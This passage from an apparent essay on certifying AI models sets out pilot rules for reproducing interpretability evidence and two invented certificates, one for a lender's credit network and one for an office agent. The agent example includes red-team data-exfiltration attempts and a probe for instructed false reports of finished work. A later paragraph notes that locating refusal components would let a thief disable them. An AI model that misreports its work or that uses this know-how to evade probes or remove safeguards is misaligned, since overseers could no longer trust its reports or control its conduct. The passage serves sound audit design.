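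P3 sets minimum results in advance. The probe must give a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one at least 95% of the time. Disabling the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison before and after training must show a positive difference. The verifier or another independent body sets these minimums, and the developer can't negotiate them down.

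Two of these minimums look too low. Suppose the model refuses 98% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of two points between batches. If disabling a component lowered refusals to 95%, that would meet the second minimum, even though the model would still refuse nearly every dangerous request without it. Any positive difference meets the third minimum, so if safety training had no effect on the signal, random variation alone would meet it about half the time.

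Under P4, the verifier repeats the analysis in a secure enclave, protected hardware that keeps the weights and training data sealed. She follows the developer's published code and records any departure from it. This should catch invented or miscalculated results, but it would not show whether another reasonable analysis would find a different circuit. To test that, the pilot could add the filability rule, which requires most of a range of analyses to agree.

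P5 fixes the computing budget in advance, for example at one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip. This prevents the developer from running up costs and the verifier from searching until she finds something wrong. It also limits how many alternative analyses she can try.

P6 requires the verifier to publish a report even if the results reproduce only partly or not at all. This is the pilot's best protection against selective filing, provided the developer can't withdraw before the report is published.

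According to Seth and Sankarapu, probes and some component tests can already run in enclaves on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full component tests on models above about 400 billion parameters are not yet practical, and neither is any comparison that needs the model from before safety training. A pilot started now would probably lack one of the three kinds of evidence, so their answer to the objection that internal evidence may be fragile too is weaker.

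The pilot tests whether the model refuses certain requests, and ordinary behavioural tests can settle much of that. The claim that motivates the pilot, that the model has no hidden objective, does not fit P1 because nobody knows how to label test cases for it. The pilot would still show whether two laboratories can reproduce internal evidence at all, which a certifier needs to know first.

### Two invented certificates

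The companies, tests and results in this example are invented. The first applicant, the lender, wants to certify its refusal letters. It claims that fewer than 1% of them give the wrong main reason.

The scheme sorts the network's 300 inputs into 12 groups, such as income, debts and missed payments. The auditor draws 473 refusals at random after the lender has fixed the versions of its network and explanation tool. For each refusal, she replaces one group at a time with the values of a similar applicant whom the lender approved. The main reason in the letter counts as right if replacing the group it names lowers the predicted risk the most. The lender passes if at most one letter is wrong, which supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of its refusal letters give the wrong main reason.

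Following Rudin's weaker rule, the lender must also report how well its best points table performs, with no pass mark. The measure is how often a model gives the higher risk to the borrower who defaulted, when it compares one who defaulted with one who repaid. The certificate reads:

> This certificate covers version 14 of the credit network and version 3 of its explanation tool, for personal loans. The main reason was right in 472 of 473 refusal letters drawn at random. This supports the claim that fewer than 1% of letters name the wrong main reason, by the scheme's test. The network ranked 79% of pairs of past borrowers correctly, compared with 78% for the lender's best points table. The certification body did not examine how the network computes its scores, whether any part of it stands in for ethnicity, or the combined effect of several inputs.

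A bank can learn from this that the letters are probably right and that the lender would lose about one percentage point by using a readable model. The bank may well ask why the lender keeps the network.

The second applicant sells a general-purpose agent that reads email, writes reports and makes payments for office workers. It first asks for a certificate that the agent does not deceive its users. The certification body refuses to assess this claim, because the scheme has no accepted test for it. The developer then makes two narrower claims:

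- The agent can't send data outside the customer's network without a person's approval. A team with the agent's permissions tries to do so for 300 hours, and the agent passes if every attempt fails.
- A probe detects at least 95% of false reports of finished work that testers instruct the agent to write, and flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest reports. The auditor uses 300 false reports and 3,000 honest ones that the developer has not seen. The probe passes with at most eight misses and no false alarms.

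The first claim belongs to the basic certificate and the second to the optional module. The agent passes the first test and the probe fails the second. Under the scheme's rules, the certificate has to include both results:

> This certificate covers version 2.1 of the agent with the tools and permissions listed in the annex. A team tried for 300 hours to send data outside the customer's network without approval and failed. The agent's developer also applied for the optional probe module but did not obtain it. The probe missed 6 of 300 instructed false reports and flagged 27 of 3,000 honest reports, where the limit was zero. The certification body did not examine whether the agent has a hidden objective, whether it deceives users without instruction, or how its developer trained it.

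The probe's false-alarm rate of 0.9% is similar to the best published results for deception probes, so the limit of 1 in 1,000 may be too strict for current methods. But where deception is rare, almost all of the probe's alarms would be false. The scheme owner should base the limit on how many false alarms customers can handle, even if nobody passes at first.

Some developers will not apply if they have to publish a failure. The scheme could let them try the test privately beforehand, but on different cases, so that they can't adjust the probe to the official ones.

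### Cost, trade secrets and stolen weights

The lender's test is quick, because a computer can make the 12 replacements for each letter in seconds. Building a good points table takes more work. Rudin acknowledges that readable models take expertise and computing time that many organisations lack, but argues that this costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. For the agent, the main expense is checking that the 3,000 honest reports really are honest, which would take an expert 250 hours at five minutes per report. For a frontier developer, this is small beside the cost of even a basic audit, but it could be a reason for a small company to skip an optional module, and a good argument against a universal requirement.

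Trade secrets matter most when the readable model is the product. A company that charges for each prediction has no obvious way to make money from a model made of three published rules. Rudin suggests paying the developer a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, which might suit courts and hospitals better than competing lenders. Certification can also work without publication. A lender could show its points table to the auditor in confidence, and the certificate could describe the model as readable to the auditor but closed to the public.

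With frontier models, the greater danger is that someone will steal the weights. Secure enclaves reduce this risk, but Seth and Sankarapu say that current ones can't run the largest models without prohibitive overhead. For those models, auditors would have to work on the developer's computers, as METR does at Anthropic, and trust more of what the developer shows them. Few organisations could do this work. Seth and Sankarapu discuss evaluators that are mostly in the United States and Britain, and recommend public funding to develop others.

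Publishing the evidence is risky because an analysis that shows which components make a model refuse dangerous requests would also help someone who had stolen the weights disable those components. A scheme could publish the claim, the method and the results but keep the location of the components confidential. Outside researchers could not then repeat the analysis, so the scheme should have a second accredited auditor repeat it.
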